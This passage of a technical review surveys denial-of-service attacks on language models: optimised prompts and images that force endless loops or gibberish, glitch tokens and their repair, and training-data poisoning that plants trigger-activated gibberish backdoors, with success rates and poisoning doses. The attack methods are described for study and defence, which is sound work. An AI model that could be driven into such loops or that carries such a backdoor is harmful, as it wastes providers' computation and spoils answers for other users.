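The Engorgio paper also measured the effect on other users by running StableLM on a rented cloud server. When 1 user in 10, or 5 in 100, sent Engorgio prompts, everyone else waited much longer. Normal requests still took the usual time to process, but they had to queue behind the long ones, and the number of requests completed per minute dropped almost to zero.

### Does suppression wear off?

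Li and colleagues argue that suppressing the end-of-sequence token gets harder as the output grows. The attack leaves the answer's structure unchanged, so the answer can still reach a natural end, and the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model reads.

Raising the probability of stopping from 0.0001 per token, as in the earlier example, to 0.001 cuts the share of outputs that reach 4,096 tokens from about 66% to about 1.7%. Suppose a prompt holds the probability at 0.0001 for the first 1,000 tokens, after which it rises to 0.001. About 88% of outputs would reach 1,024 tokens, but only about 4% would reach 4,096. Dong and colleagues ran most of their tests with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which could hide this kind of fading in a prompt's effect.

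The few longer tests of Engorgio give mixed evidence on whether its effect wears off as outputs get longer. On LLaMA-7B, the share of outputs reaching the length limit fell from 94% to 84% when the limit doubled to 2,048 tokens. On Samantha, the share rose from 89% at 1,024 tokens to 95% at 4,096, possibly because the longest outputs had turned into loops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues include Engorgio among the attacks that push a model towards a loop, and its second loss favours text that the model can easily predict, which includes loops.

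### Aiming for a loop

Geiping and colleagues searched for 64 tokens that would make LLaMA-2 chat begin its answer with a two-word greeting repeated 24 times. They found this simpler target more effective than suppressing the end-of-sequence token, which they mention as another option. Without the attack, answers averaged 128 tokens and the longest of 50 had 178. With it, the average was 6,019 tokens, or 14,613 under greedy decoding.

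Most of that output was gibberish rather than the greeting. Some of it came after the 4,096 tokens that LLaMA-2 can normally handle, where nonsense is to be expected, but it began as soon as the repetitions broke the model's usual chat format. A single attack can therefore produce a loop, gibberish and an answer that doesn't end.

The target phrase is also a weakness, because the attack depends on the model starting with that exact string. LoopLLM, a method by Li and colleagues, instead encourages repetition anywhere in the answer. They first measured *entropy*, a model's uncertainty about the next token, which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. In models trained for conversation, repetition in the user's message did not lower the entropy of the answer, but a few repetitions in the answer itself lowered it quickly. These models have learned to ignore repeated junk in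 a question, so the attacker has to get the model to copy the junk into its answer.

LoopLLM adds a 30-token suffix to an ordinary question. The suffix starts as a short segment repeated over and over, and the search then alters it to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cycle} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{c} p_i(t_j)$$

*N* is the length of the output, and $t_1$ to $t_c$ are the tokens of the segment. At each position, the loss depends on the combined probability of all the segment's tokens, so it can be low whichever of them the model favours, in any order. A combined probability of 0.01 at every position gives a loss of about 4.6, and 0.9 gives about 0.1. The loss has no term for the end-of-sequence token, but a model that gives 99% of the probability to the segment's tokens has at most 1% left for stopping.

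Li and colleagues tested 12 open models on 100 questions. The next table compares LoopLLM, using a one-token segment, with Engorgio and with LLMEffiChecker, an earlier method that makes small changes to a prompt's words. The percentages are success rates.

| Model | Limit | Ordinary | LLMEffiChecker | Engorgio | LoopLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 8,192 | 298 tokens, 0% | 1,497 tokens, 19% | 461 tokens, 2% | 7,439 tokens, 91% |
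| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 353 tokens, 2% | 1,486 tokens, 23% | 396 tokens, 1% | 3,892 tokens, 94% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2,048 | 233 tokens, 1% | 815 tokens, 22% | 285 tokens, 1% | 1,507 tokens, 68% |
| StableLM-3B | 1,024 | 222 tokens, 0% | 619 tokens, 28% | 353 tokens, 4% | 712 tokens, 46% |

A five-token segment was usually somewhat less effective, reaching 78% on Llama-2-13B, and segments of ten random tokens were less effective still. Short patterns seem easier for a model to pick up.

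The success rate is based on a lenient test. Li and colleagues ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if more than 12.5% of the runs (at least three) reached the limit. A prompt that worked only one time in five would pass this test about 65% of the time. The average lengths suggest that the better prompts were much more reliable than that. If 91% of the prompts for Llama-2-13B had reached the limit on every run and the rest had no effect, the average would have been about 7,480 tokens, close to the reported 7,439.

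On GLM4-9B, LoopLLM succeeded with 68% of prompts under greedy decoding and 84% at a temperature of 0.6, although greedy decoding is normally the most prone to loops. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding never picks the segment's tokens while another token is slightly more probable, so the loop never starts. The scoring rule may also contribute, because greedy decoding gives the same output on all 16 runs, whereas sampling gives a prompt 16 chances to succeed three times. But average output length also rose with sampling, from 818 to 913 tokens, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

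Engorgio's poor results are harder to explain. On Vicuna-7B, Dong and colleagues drove 60% of outputs to the length limit, while Li and colleagues report a 1% success rate for the same method. Li and colleagues suspect that Engorgio suits plain text completion and fails when a chat template surrounds the prompt. Without a template, it reached 74% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 26% for ordinary prompts and 100% for LoopLLM. However, Dong and colleagues had included each model's template in their own search. Li and colleagues also attached the Engorgio string to a real question, which gives the model something sensible to answer. Differences in temperature may also have contributed. The comparison is good evidence that LoopLLM works better as a suffix, but it doesn't show that Engorgio generally fails in conversation.

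### Loops that cannot end

An output cut off at a length limit might have stopped one token later, so reaching the limit doesn't prove that a loop is endless. Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024) worked out in *Non-Halting Queries* when a loop is certain to continue forever. Their proof assumes a temperature of zero (greedy decoding) and a context of *w* tokens, beyond which the model no longer sees the oldest text.

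Suppose a model with a context window of *w* tokens starts its answer with *b* ordinary tokens and then repeats a cycle of *c* tokens. After *b* + *w* tokens, the prompt and the opening have dropped out of the window, which now contains only the cycle. After another *c* tokens, the window contains exactly the same text again. At temperature zero, the same input always gives the same next token, so an answer that is still looping after *b* + *c* + *w* tokens will loop forever and never produce the end-of-sequence token. With an opening of 20 tokens, a cycle of 5 and a window of 8,192, this takes 8,217 tokens. Hammouri and colleagues call such a cycle a *fixed point*, because the process keeps returning to the state it started from.

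The proof covers fewer real cases than the name "non-halting" suggests. At any temperature above zero, the model will eventually stop unless its probability of stopping shrinks towards zero. Most services also cap the length of an answer, and software that halts when the context is full stops before the prompt drops out of view. In practice, a non-halting query makes the model loop until something else stops it.

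Hammouri and colleagues first noticed this looping when they gave random, nonsensical questions to a system that looks up documents before answering. In base models, a prompt that already repeats is enough to start a loop. Models trained to follow instructions resist this, so the researchers placed the repeating text inside an ordinary-looking instruction that doesn't ask for endless repetition. They tested this with 100 randomly chosen tokens on five popular models, and the success rate ranged from 19% on Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to 97% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack doesn't need gradients or access to the weights, and anyone who knows the pattern can write the prompt by hand.

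For each of 10,000 random two-token cycles, they also used a gradient search to look for a three-token prompt that would make Llama-3.1-8B produce it. Of the resulting prompts, 1,512 caused a non-halting loop. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with the three companies whose models were involved. Google and Meta replied that they knew of the problem, and OpenAI did not respond.

### One token, many times over

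A long run of a single token can also disrupt a model. A model that has to repeat one word many times may do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Itay Yona and colleagues linked this to the *attention sink*, the tendency of trained models to direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The sink seems to give attention heads a harmless place to direct their attention when there is no useful information for them to retrieve.

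For this to work, the model has to recognise which token is first. One clue is that the first token has nothing before it, so attention can only give it information about itself. In a long run of identical tokens, the later copies receive almost the same information as the first, because an average of identical vectors is that same vector. They then look like first tokens and attract attention that should go elsewhere, which disturbs the rest of the computation. Yona and colleagues propose a targeted patch to this mechanism, which would address the confusion over first tokens, but there is no obvious reason it would stop loops that depend on copying.

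Repeated tokens can cause loops as well as drift. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues adapted the repeated-token setting for one of their attacks by placing a short run of one token at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues as its own unfinished answer. This fits Li and colleagues' entropy measurements, in which repetition in the answer had far more effect than repetition in the question. The attack requires an interface that lets the attacker write the beginning of the reply, which some programming interfaces allow but ordinary chat windows don't.

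### Why images are easier to search

An attacker can adjust an image more gradually than text. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If the gradient indicates that making a pixel slightly redder would lower the loss, the program can do so and change all the other values in the same step. With text, a small step in a useful direction usually lands between tokens, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect.

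The standard procedure, *projected gradient descent*, repeatedly nudges every pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss and undoes any part of the change that exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 8 on the 255-point scale, for instance, the altered image looks nearly the same as the original to a person. The written question doesn't have to change, so a user could ask a normal question about a picture that someone else has tampered with.

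RECITE, an attack that Gao and colleagues published in 2025, uses this procedure with a repeated token as its target. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran it on three image-reading models with no defence switched on, the outputs were close to the limits:

| Model | Limit | Average length | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 2,048 | 1,866 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 100% |
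| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4,096 | 3,611 | 88% |

These percentages measure how reliably the selected images work when used again. They aren't success rates, because they leave out the images that failed selection. The researchers wanted looping examples on which to test a defence, so they kept an image only if it had already made the model repeat a cycle of one or two tokens at least ten times in a row. Even selected examples don't always cause a loop again. Suffixes made with LoopLLM's loss went through the same screening on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and only 32% of them produced loops in the final test.

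Fu and colleagues also introduced LingoLoop in 2025. According to a summary by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the attack traps the model in a narrow range of ways to describe an image, which it then repeats over and over. They add that most attacks on these models alter either the image or the text, and that few researchers have studied attacks that combine the two or use audio or video.

### Attackers who cannot see the weights

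The weights of most commercial models are secret, so an attacker can't compute their gradients. The attacker can instead search for a prompt using an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Li and colleagues found that this works better with two open models at once. They add the gradients from both and choose replacements that lower the combined loss. Both models must use the same vocabulary, so that a given entry refers to the same token in each.

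| Where the search ran | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 341 tokens, 0% | 437 tokens, 0% |
| LLMEffiChecker on Llama-3.1-8B | 502 tokens, 3% | 578 tokens, 2% |
| LoopLLM on Llama-3.1-8B | 672 tokens, 22% | 648 tokens, 10% |
| LoopLLM on two Llama 3 models | 927 tokens, 43% | 894 tokens, 37% |

The limit was 2,048 tokens, and the rule of three runs in 16 applied here too. The average lengths suggest that the prompts were less reliable this time. On DeepSeek-V3 the average was 927 tokens, but it would have been about 1,075 if the successful 43% had always reached the limit. Such prompts would still be practical for an attacker who wants to waste computation and can send them again, but spoiling one particular answer for another user requires a more reliable prompt.

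Attackers can also simply ask for a very long answer, but this has little effect on models trained for conversation. When Li and colleagues added phrases that asked for an endless answer, average length on Llama-2-13B rose from 298 tokens to 541, and only 2% of prompts met the success criterion. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a similar request shortened Samantha's outputs from 232 tokens to 82. Base models followed the request more closely, and the average on LLaMA-30B rose from 622 tokens to 1,005.

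Plain language can probably do more than these crude requests did. Asking for a separate entry on each of 500 towns, for example, gives the model a legitimate reason to write at length. The Crabs attack, described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, similarly expands a question into a tree of sub-questions so that a complete answer has to be long. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also list natural instructions among the methods that produce excessive output, citing *NaturalSloth* (2026) by Yiming Chen and colleagues. Long output that stays on topic and ends normally is overthinking, not degenerate output, whereas the hand-written prompts of Hammouri and colleagues produce actual loops.

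### Loops in reasoning

Models that reason before answering have more chances to go wrong, because they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. According to a summary by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *RECUR* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reasoning can get stuck in repeated cycles of reflection. A model might check an answer, doubt the check, and check again in much the same words. Each step looks like sensible caution, so this kind of loop is harder to recognise than one that repeats a comma.

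Other attacks cause overthinking without a loop, for example by planting a distracting problem in a document that the model will read.

Simple loops are also possible in recent reasoning models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used gradient search, LoopLLM's loss and repetition at the start of the reply to build sets of looping examples for Qwen3.6-27B, GLM-4.7-Flash and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They screened these examples in the same way as the images, so the results show that such inputs exist for current open models but not how hard they are to find. The screening would also have discarded any loop with a cycle longer than two tokens, including reflective loops.

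### What is known about commercial models

GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that most research relies on access to the weights, which makes commercial systems hard to study, especially for loops. They also criticise the field for comparing model sizes within one family rather than tracking the problem across generations.

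Newer commercial models may well resist the published prompts, but outsiders would have trouble finding out why. When a model gives a short answer, better training may have made it less prone to loops, the provider's software may have detected a loop and cut it off, or the provider may have blocked one well-known string while similar strings still work.

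## What are glitch tokens, and can they be repaired?

A *glitch token* is a single vocabulary entry that a model can't process normally, and it can spoil the answer to an otherwise ordinary question. According to *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), members of the online forum LessWrong first explored the problem in 2023, with strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that confused the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-J.

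*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical case. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, answered sensibly when asked about the game studio Nitrome. Deleting one space from the question turned "TheNitrome" into a single token, and the model wrote about curry instead.

### How they get into the vocabulary

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training it, most often with *byte-pair encoding*. This method starts with very short units, such as single bytes, and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text. It adds the merged pair to the vocabulary and repeats the step until the vocabulary is large enough. For example, "t" and "h" might merge early on, and then "th" and "e".

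Each entry then gets a vector, its *embedding*, which is what the model works with. Embeddings start as random numbers. Each training step mainly adjusts the embeddings of tokens in the current text, so the embedding of a token that hardly ever appears stays close to its random starting values. The later layers also get almost no training on that token.

A string can be frequent in the vocabulary sample but rare in the training text. Suppose the sample includes a forum where one member has posted hundreds of thousands of times. The member's user name may become a token. If the developers later remove that forum from the training text, the token will almost never appear in training.

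Other rare tokens are probably left over from the merging process. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the token "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model. The tokenizer needs it to build the longer token "Infrastructure", which replaces it in the finished sequence, so the model would seldom receive "rastructure" by itself.

Rarity can't explain every token that researchers call a glitch. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text on average in three collections of chat data, a high share for tokens supposedly absent from training data. One of them was "wurden", a common German word that Llama-2-13B changed to "werden". The two Llama 2 models in the study use the same tokenizer but shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, so a model's size and training evidently matter as well as its vocabulary.

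### What 7,895 glitch tokens did

Li and colleagues tested seven models, all now several generations old, which between them use three vocabularies totalling 182,517 tokens. They asked the models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch if it failed any of these tests, and found 7,895.

Three of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into five categories: misspellings, refusals, unrelated answers, answers that restated the question or asked about it, and random characters. The table shows the share of wrong answers that were misspellings and the share that were random characters on two of the tests.

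| Model | Repeating: misspelt | Repeating: random characters | Spelling: misspelt | Spelling: random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 13% | 53% | 37% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 80% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 72% | 26% | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 47% | 47% | 8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 21% | 39% | 31% | 34% |

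On the counting test, every failure was simply a wrong number.

Random characters are the category closest to gibberish, and their share ranges from 8% to 80% depending on the model and the test. But Li and colleagues describe this symptom as a response to tokens that contain no letters. In one example, Mistral-7B answered a short string of symbols with four carets, which is incoherent but much shorter than a page of nonsense.

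In the "question repetition" category, which accounts for 16% to 35% of failures on these two tests, the model restates the request or asks for the string it has apparently not received. Neither this category nor the other four cover looping, so we can't tell from the study how often glitch tokens cause loops.

With no limit on output, prompts with glitch tokens produced replies averaging 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens. Replies may have been somewhat longer in general, or a few may have been extremely long. The average would have been about the same if 3.4% of replies had run to 4,096 tokens and the rest had stayed at 59.

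The number of glitch tokens found also depends heavily on the test. In the ten newer models that Tang and colleagues examined, 45% of the glitch tokens passed the repetition test and failed only at spelling or counting. A model that can copy a word but miscounts its letters has a weakness that wouldn't do much damage to its output.

### Finding them faster

Testing a whole vocabulary is slow. It took Li and colleagues about six hours per model on average, so they developed GlitchHunter, which relies on the fact that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. (If many of them have barely moved from where they started, this is what one would expect.) GlitchHunter works as follows:

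1. Link each token to the 50 tokens with the closest embeddings.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters.
3. Test 5% of the tokens in each cluster, and discard clusters whose sample contains no glitch tokens.
4. Repeat with the remaining tokens until the set stops shrinking.

This detection method took about 83 minutes on average across eight open models, based on the times listed for each model. More than 99% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, but it found only 63% of all glitch tokens.

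GlitchProber, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, detects glitch tokens from the model's internal activity. They found that glitch tokens produced unusual attention patterns and scattered activity in the feed-forward networks, and that in Llama-2-7B the differences from normal tokens were larger in later layers. GlitchProber tests a random 10% of the vocabulary by asking the model to repeat each token, then trains a simple classifier to distinguish glitch tokens from normal ones by their internal activity. The classifier needs only one pass through the model for each remaining token, whereas the repetition test generates about 20 tokens. The tool then runs the repetition test on every token the classifier has flagged.

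GlitchProber's reports were 100% correct largely because this final check is the same test that defines a glitch token. The tool found 64% of the glitch tokens in five models and took about an hour and a half per model.

In the same comparison, GlitchHunter found only 27% of them. On Llama-2-7B, it found 30% of the glitch tokens, compared with 65% in the original study, although the number it found rose from about 1,494 to 1,955. The percentage fell because Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in this model, almost three times the roughly 2,300 implied by the original figures.

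In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead search for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on ten models.

### Repair inside the model

GlitchProber can also correct a model's activity while the model is running. It first identifies neurons that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and neurons that are active for none of them. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber boosts the first group and suppresses the second in selected middle and later layers. This repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 38% in Mistral-7B to 63% in Llama-2-7B.

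As a side effect, it reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%, and the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 12.9% to 10.3%. Fine-tuning had far worse side effects. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 3,000 examples of repeating strings, the model scored 22.9% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four options, and solved 0.9% of the programming problems.

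Two later methods alter the model more selectively. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduce GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It blends a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) add small trained branches that switch on only for particular inputs, and they report repairing 87% of glitch tokens.

### Repair by splitting the token

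A simpler idea is to keep the glitch token from reaching the model. The same text can usually be split into other tokens, such as "th" and "e" for "the", and models often perform well even when the split is unusual.

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, many of which depend on the same rules. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the deletion broke more tokens (about 10,300) than it fixed (about 8,100).

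GlitchPatch, which they published as a preprint in October 2026, leaves the tokenizer's rules alone and looks for the best replacement for each glitch token separately:

1. List the ways to write the same text with normal tokens, adding no more than eight.
2. Rank them with a quick score, based on how often the pieces and neighbouring pairs fail simple tests, and keep the best eight.
3. Try these in full prompts. Discard any that fail one of three basic checks, and score the others on 12 further prompts.
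4. Test the winner on four new prompts, and save it only if it passes all four.

With the default settings, the score in the third step is:

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

$N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of prompts the replacement fixes, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number it breaks, $m_+$ is the number the model passed with the original token, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the model originally passed six of the 12 prompts. A replacement that fixes five of the six it failed, breaks none and adds two tokens scores about 0.41. If it also breaks one, the score drops to 0.08, barely above the required 0.05.

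When a user's text contains a known glitch token, the software swaps in the saved sequence after the tokenizer has run. The text and the model's weights stay the same. Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with the other methods on ten models:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Set-up time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal activity | 25% | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
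| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Added branches | 71% | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them. Replacing a glitch token could still affect the words around it, so the researchers asked 1,500 questions about neighbouring text. The repair corrected six wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong, a negligible difference.

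Both GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did worse here than in their own papers. GlitchProber repaired only 23% even when Tang and colleagues counted just the tokens that fail the repetition test, so a broader definition of glitch tokens doesn't explain its result. The 85% for GlitchPatch also comes from its own developers, and may be lower when others test it.

Providers have to rebuild GlitchPatch's rules whenever they change the model. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no usable replacement, and the method doesn't prevent failures that arise when the model itself produces a glitch token. The tests stopped every answer at 64 tokens and marked it only right or wrong, so an endless loop would have counted the same as any other wrong answer. The results therefore don't show how well GlitchPatch prevents loops or gibberish.

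### How useful are they to an attacker?

Glitch tokens are easy to find. Li and colleagues found them in GPT-4 through its API, without access to its weights. But replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, which wastes little computation compared with the optimised prompts in the last section, which can produce replies thousands of tokens long. A list made for one model also works only partly on another; for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shared about 65% of their glitch tokens.

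An attacker could do more harm by planting a glitch token in text that other people's models will process, such as a product name or a piece of code. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models on tasks of this kind. The models gave relevant answers to 44% of questions about something with a glitch token in its name, and correctly copied 40% of sentences containing one. GlitchPatch raised these figures to 69% and 66%. These gains of about 26 points each are a better guide to the harm the tokens cause than the failure rates, because models make some mistakes on such tasks even without glitch tokens.

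These failures were accidental. An attacker could try to exploit them, but the researchers didn't stage an attack. Many of the resulting answers would be fluent. In one example, a model mistook an icon library for a game about building forts.

The same team tested glitch tokens in harmful requests. Three models gave unsafe answers to 23% of these requests before GlitchPatch's repair and 6% after it. This suggests that glitch tokens can weaken a model's safety training, but an attacker who wants harmful instructions needs a coherent answer.

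Tang and colleagues also cite online reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop. Ordinary repeated text can also cause loops, so the loop alone doesn't show that a glitch token was responsible, let alone that anyone caused it deliberately.

*Special tokens*, the control markers that separate parts of a conversation, are different from glitch tokens, but attackers can exploit them too. In *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu described how a single prompt made up of special tokens can crash the software that runs a model. This weakness is in the software, and the model's embeddings may be sound.

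*The Trojan in the Vocabulary* demonstrates a deliberate attack that is much closer to a glitch token. Developers sometimes transplant vocabulary from one model, the donor, into another. The software represents each new token as a mixture of tokens that both models share, then uses the same mixture to build the token's embedding in the receiving model. The attacker adds a "breaker token" to the donor, designed to do almost nothing there but to appear frequently in the receiving model's output and ruin it. The effect persisted through fine-tuning and merging with other models. Checking the donor's behaviour would reveal little, so developers would need to test the receiving model after the transplant.

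## How does poisoned training data plant a gibberish response, and can it be removed?

Most glitch tokens are accidents. An attacker who can add text to a model's training data can create a similar weakness on purpose, by teaching the model to answer with gibberish whenever a chosen trigger appears. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a *backdoor*. A backdoored model answers normally when the trigger is absent, so its developers can test it thoroughly and release it without finding the backdoor.

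Attackers can poison either of a model's two training stages. During *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, where anyone can publish. During *post-training*, developers *fine-tune* the model on far fewer examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. These examples are harder for an outsider to tamper with, but each poisoned one can do more damage.

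### Why a model learns to produce nonsense

A poisoned document for pre-training can consist of some ordinary text, the trigger, and then a long run of random tokens. Pre-training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the random tokens are drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model that still predicts sensible text after the trigger might give each of them a probability of 0.0000001, for a loss of about 16 per token. Because the tokens are random, the best it can do is give every token the same probability, 0.00001, which cuts the loss to about 11.5. Training therefore pushes the model to treat all tokens as equally likely after the trigger, and sampling from those probabilities produces gibberish.

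Training on ordinary documents does little to remove the gibberish response, because those documents don't contain the trigger. It does keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact, since giving every token the same probability in every context would greatly increase the loss on normal text.

### Poisoning a share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a backdoor survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker controlled 0.1% (100 million).

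The poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with a different random string each time. An outside attacker wouldn't know how the developers format conversations, so the researchers used the formats of five other models. The poisoned models would eventually use a format different from all five, and the backdoor had to work in that format too.

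The researchers fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers, then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. To test the result, they added the trigger to new instructions and used a separate, clean model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to compute the perplexity of each answer. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that its tokens had a typical probability below 1%.

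The poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, even after both kinds of post-training. On prompts without the trigger, they did so no more often than clean models. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with less poisoned data. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried.

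They also planted a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but it did not work as intended after post-training. A safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers. Instead, the trigger often made these models produce degenerate text, possibly because they were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A developer who checked only the safety scores would have concluded that the poisoning had failed.

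Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the text of English Wikipedia by making edits just before the regular snapshots used for training. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose code Zhang and colleagues used, so such an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the total.

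The attacker need not be hostile to users in general. A website owner could put the trigger on every page so that a chatbot which retrieves the page produces nonsense instead of a summary. (A later section covers public campaigns to poison web data.)

### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens were enough to plant a gibberish response in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. An attack that needed a fixed share of the data would get harder as training sets grow. If that share were 0.1%, poisoning this model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents.

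The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran every configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

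The share of poisoned tokens shrinks as the models grow. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

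To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, at a temperature of 1, and compared the perplexity of the results. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse from about that point. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. (These figures are increases, so they can't be compared directly with the perplexity threshold of 100 in the earlier study.)

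The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. At each point, the 13-billion-parameter model had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents as the 600-million-parameter model, but on more than 20 times as much clean text. The timing was most similar with 500 poisoned documents.

One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Dilution may also matter less than it seems, because clean text without the trigger doesn't train the model to stop producing gibberish after the trigger.

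The thresholds in the two studies are close when measured in tokens. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000, while the one by Zhang and colleagues failed with about 100,000 and succeeded with a million. But Zhang and colleagues used poisoned replies only 256 bytes long, so they must have needed many more documents for the same number of tokens. It's therefore unclear whether an attacker needs a certain number of documents or a certain amount of poisoned text. The comparison is also rough, because only Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

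That difference limits what the 250-document result shows about chatbots. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in models that had only been pre-trained, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a realistic system. The earlier study did show a gibberish backdoor surviving post-training, but with at least a million poisoned tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Together, these results do not show that 250 web pages would make a commercial chatbot produce gibberish.

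It is also uncertain whether the results hold at larger scale. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens, and 10 trillion is nearly 40 times as many as the largest model in the experiment was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test this by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and checking which ones survive.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and fitted this formula to the success rate:

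$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, but a hundredfold increase in data evidently made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

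### One example in fine-tuning

A single fine-tuning example can be enough to cause loops. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first gave seven models 125 plain requests for long output, such as counting to a large number. Average output stayed below 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that models rarely write more than the longest answers in their fine-tuning data, and that one very long example might remove the limit.

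The attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which required at least ten examples. Nine were normal, and the tenth paired a request to repeat something with a response that repeated it for 16,384 tokens, the most GPT-4o could write. Fine-tuning cost less than $1.

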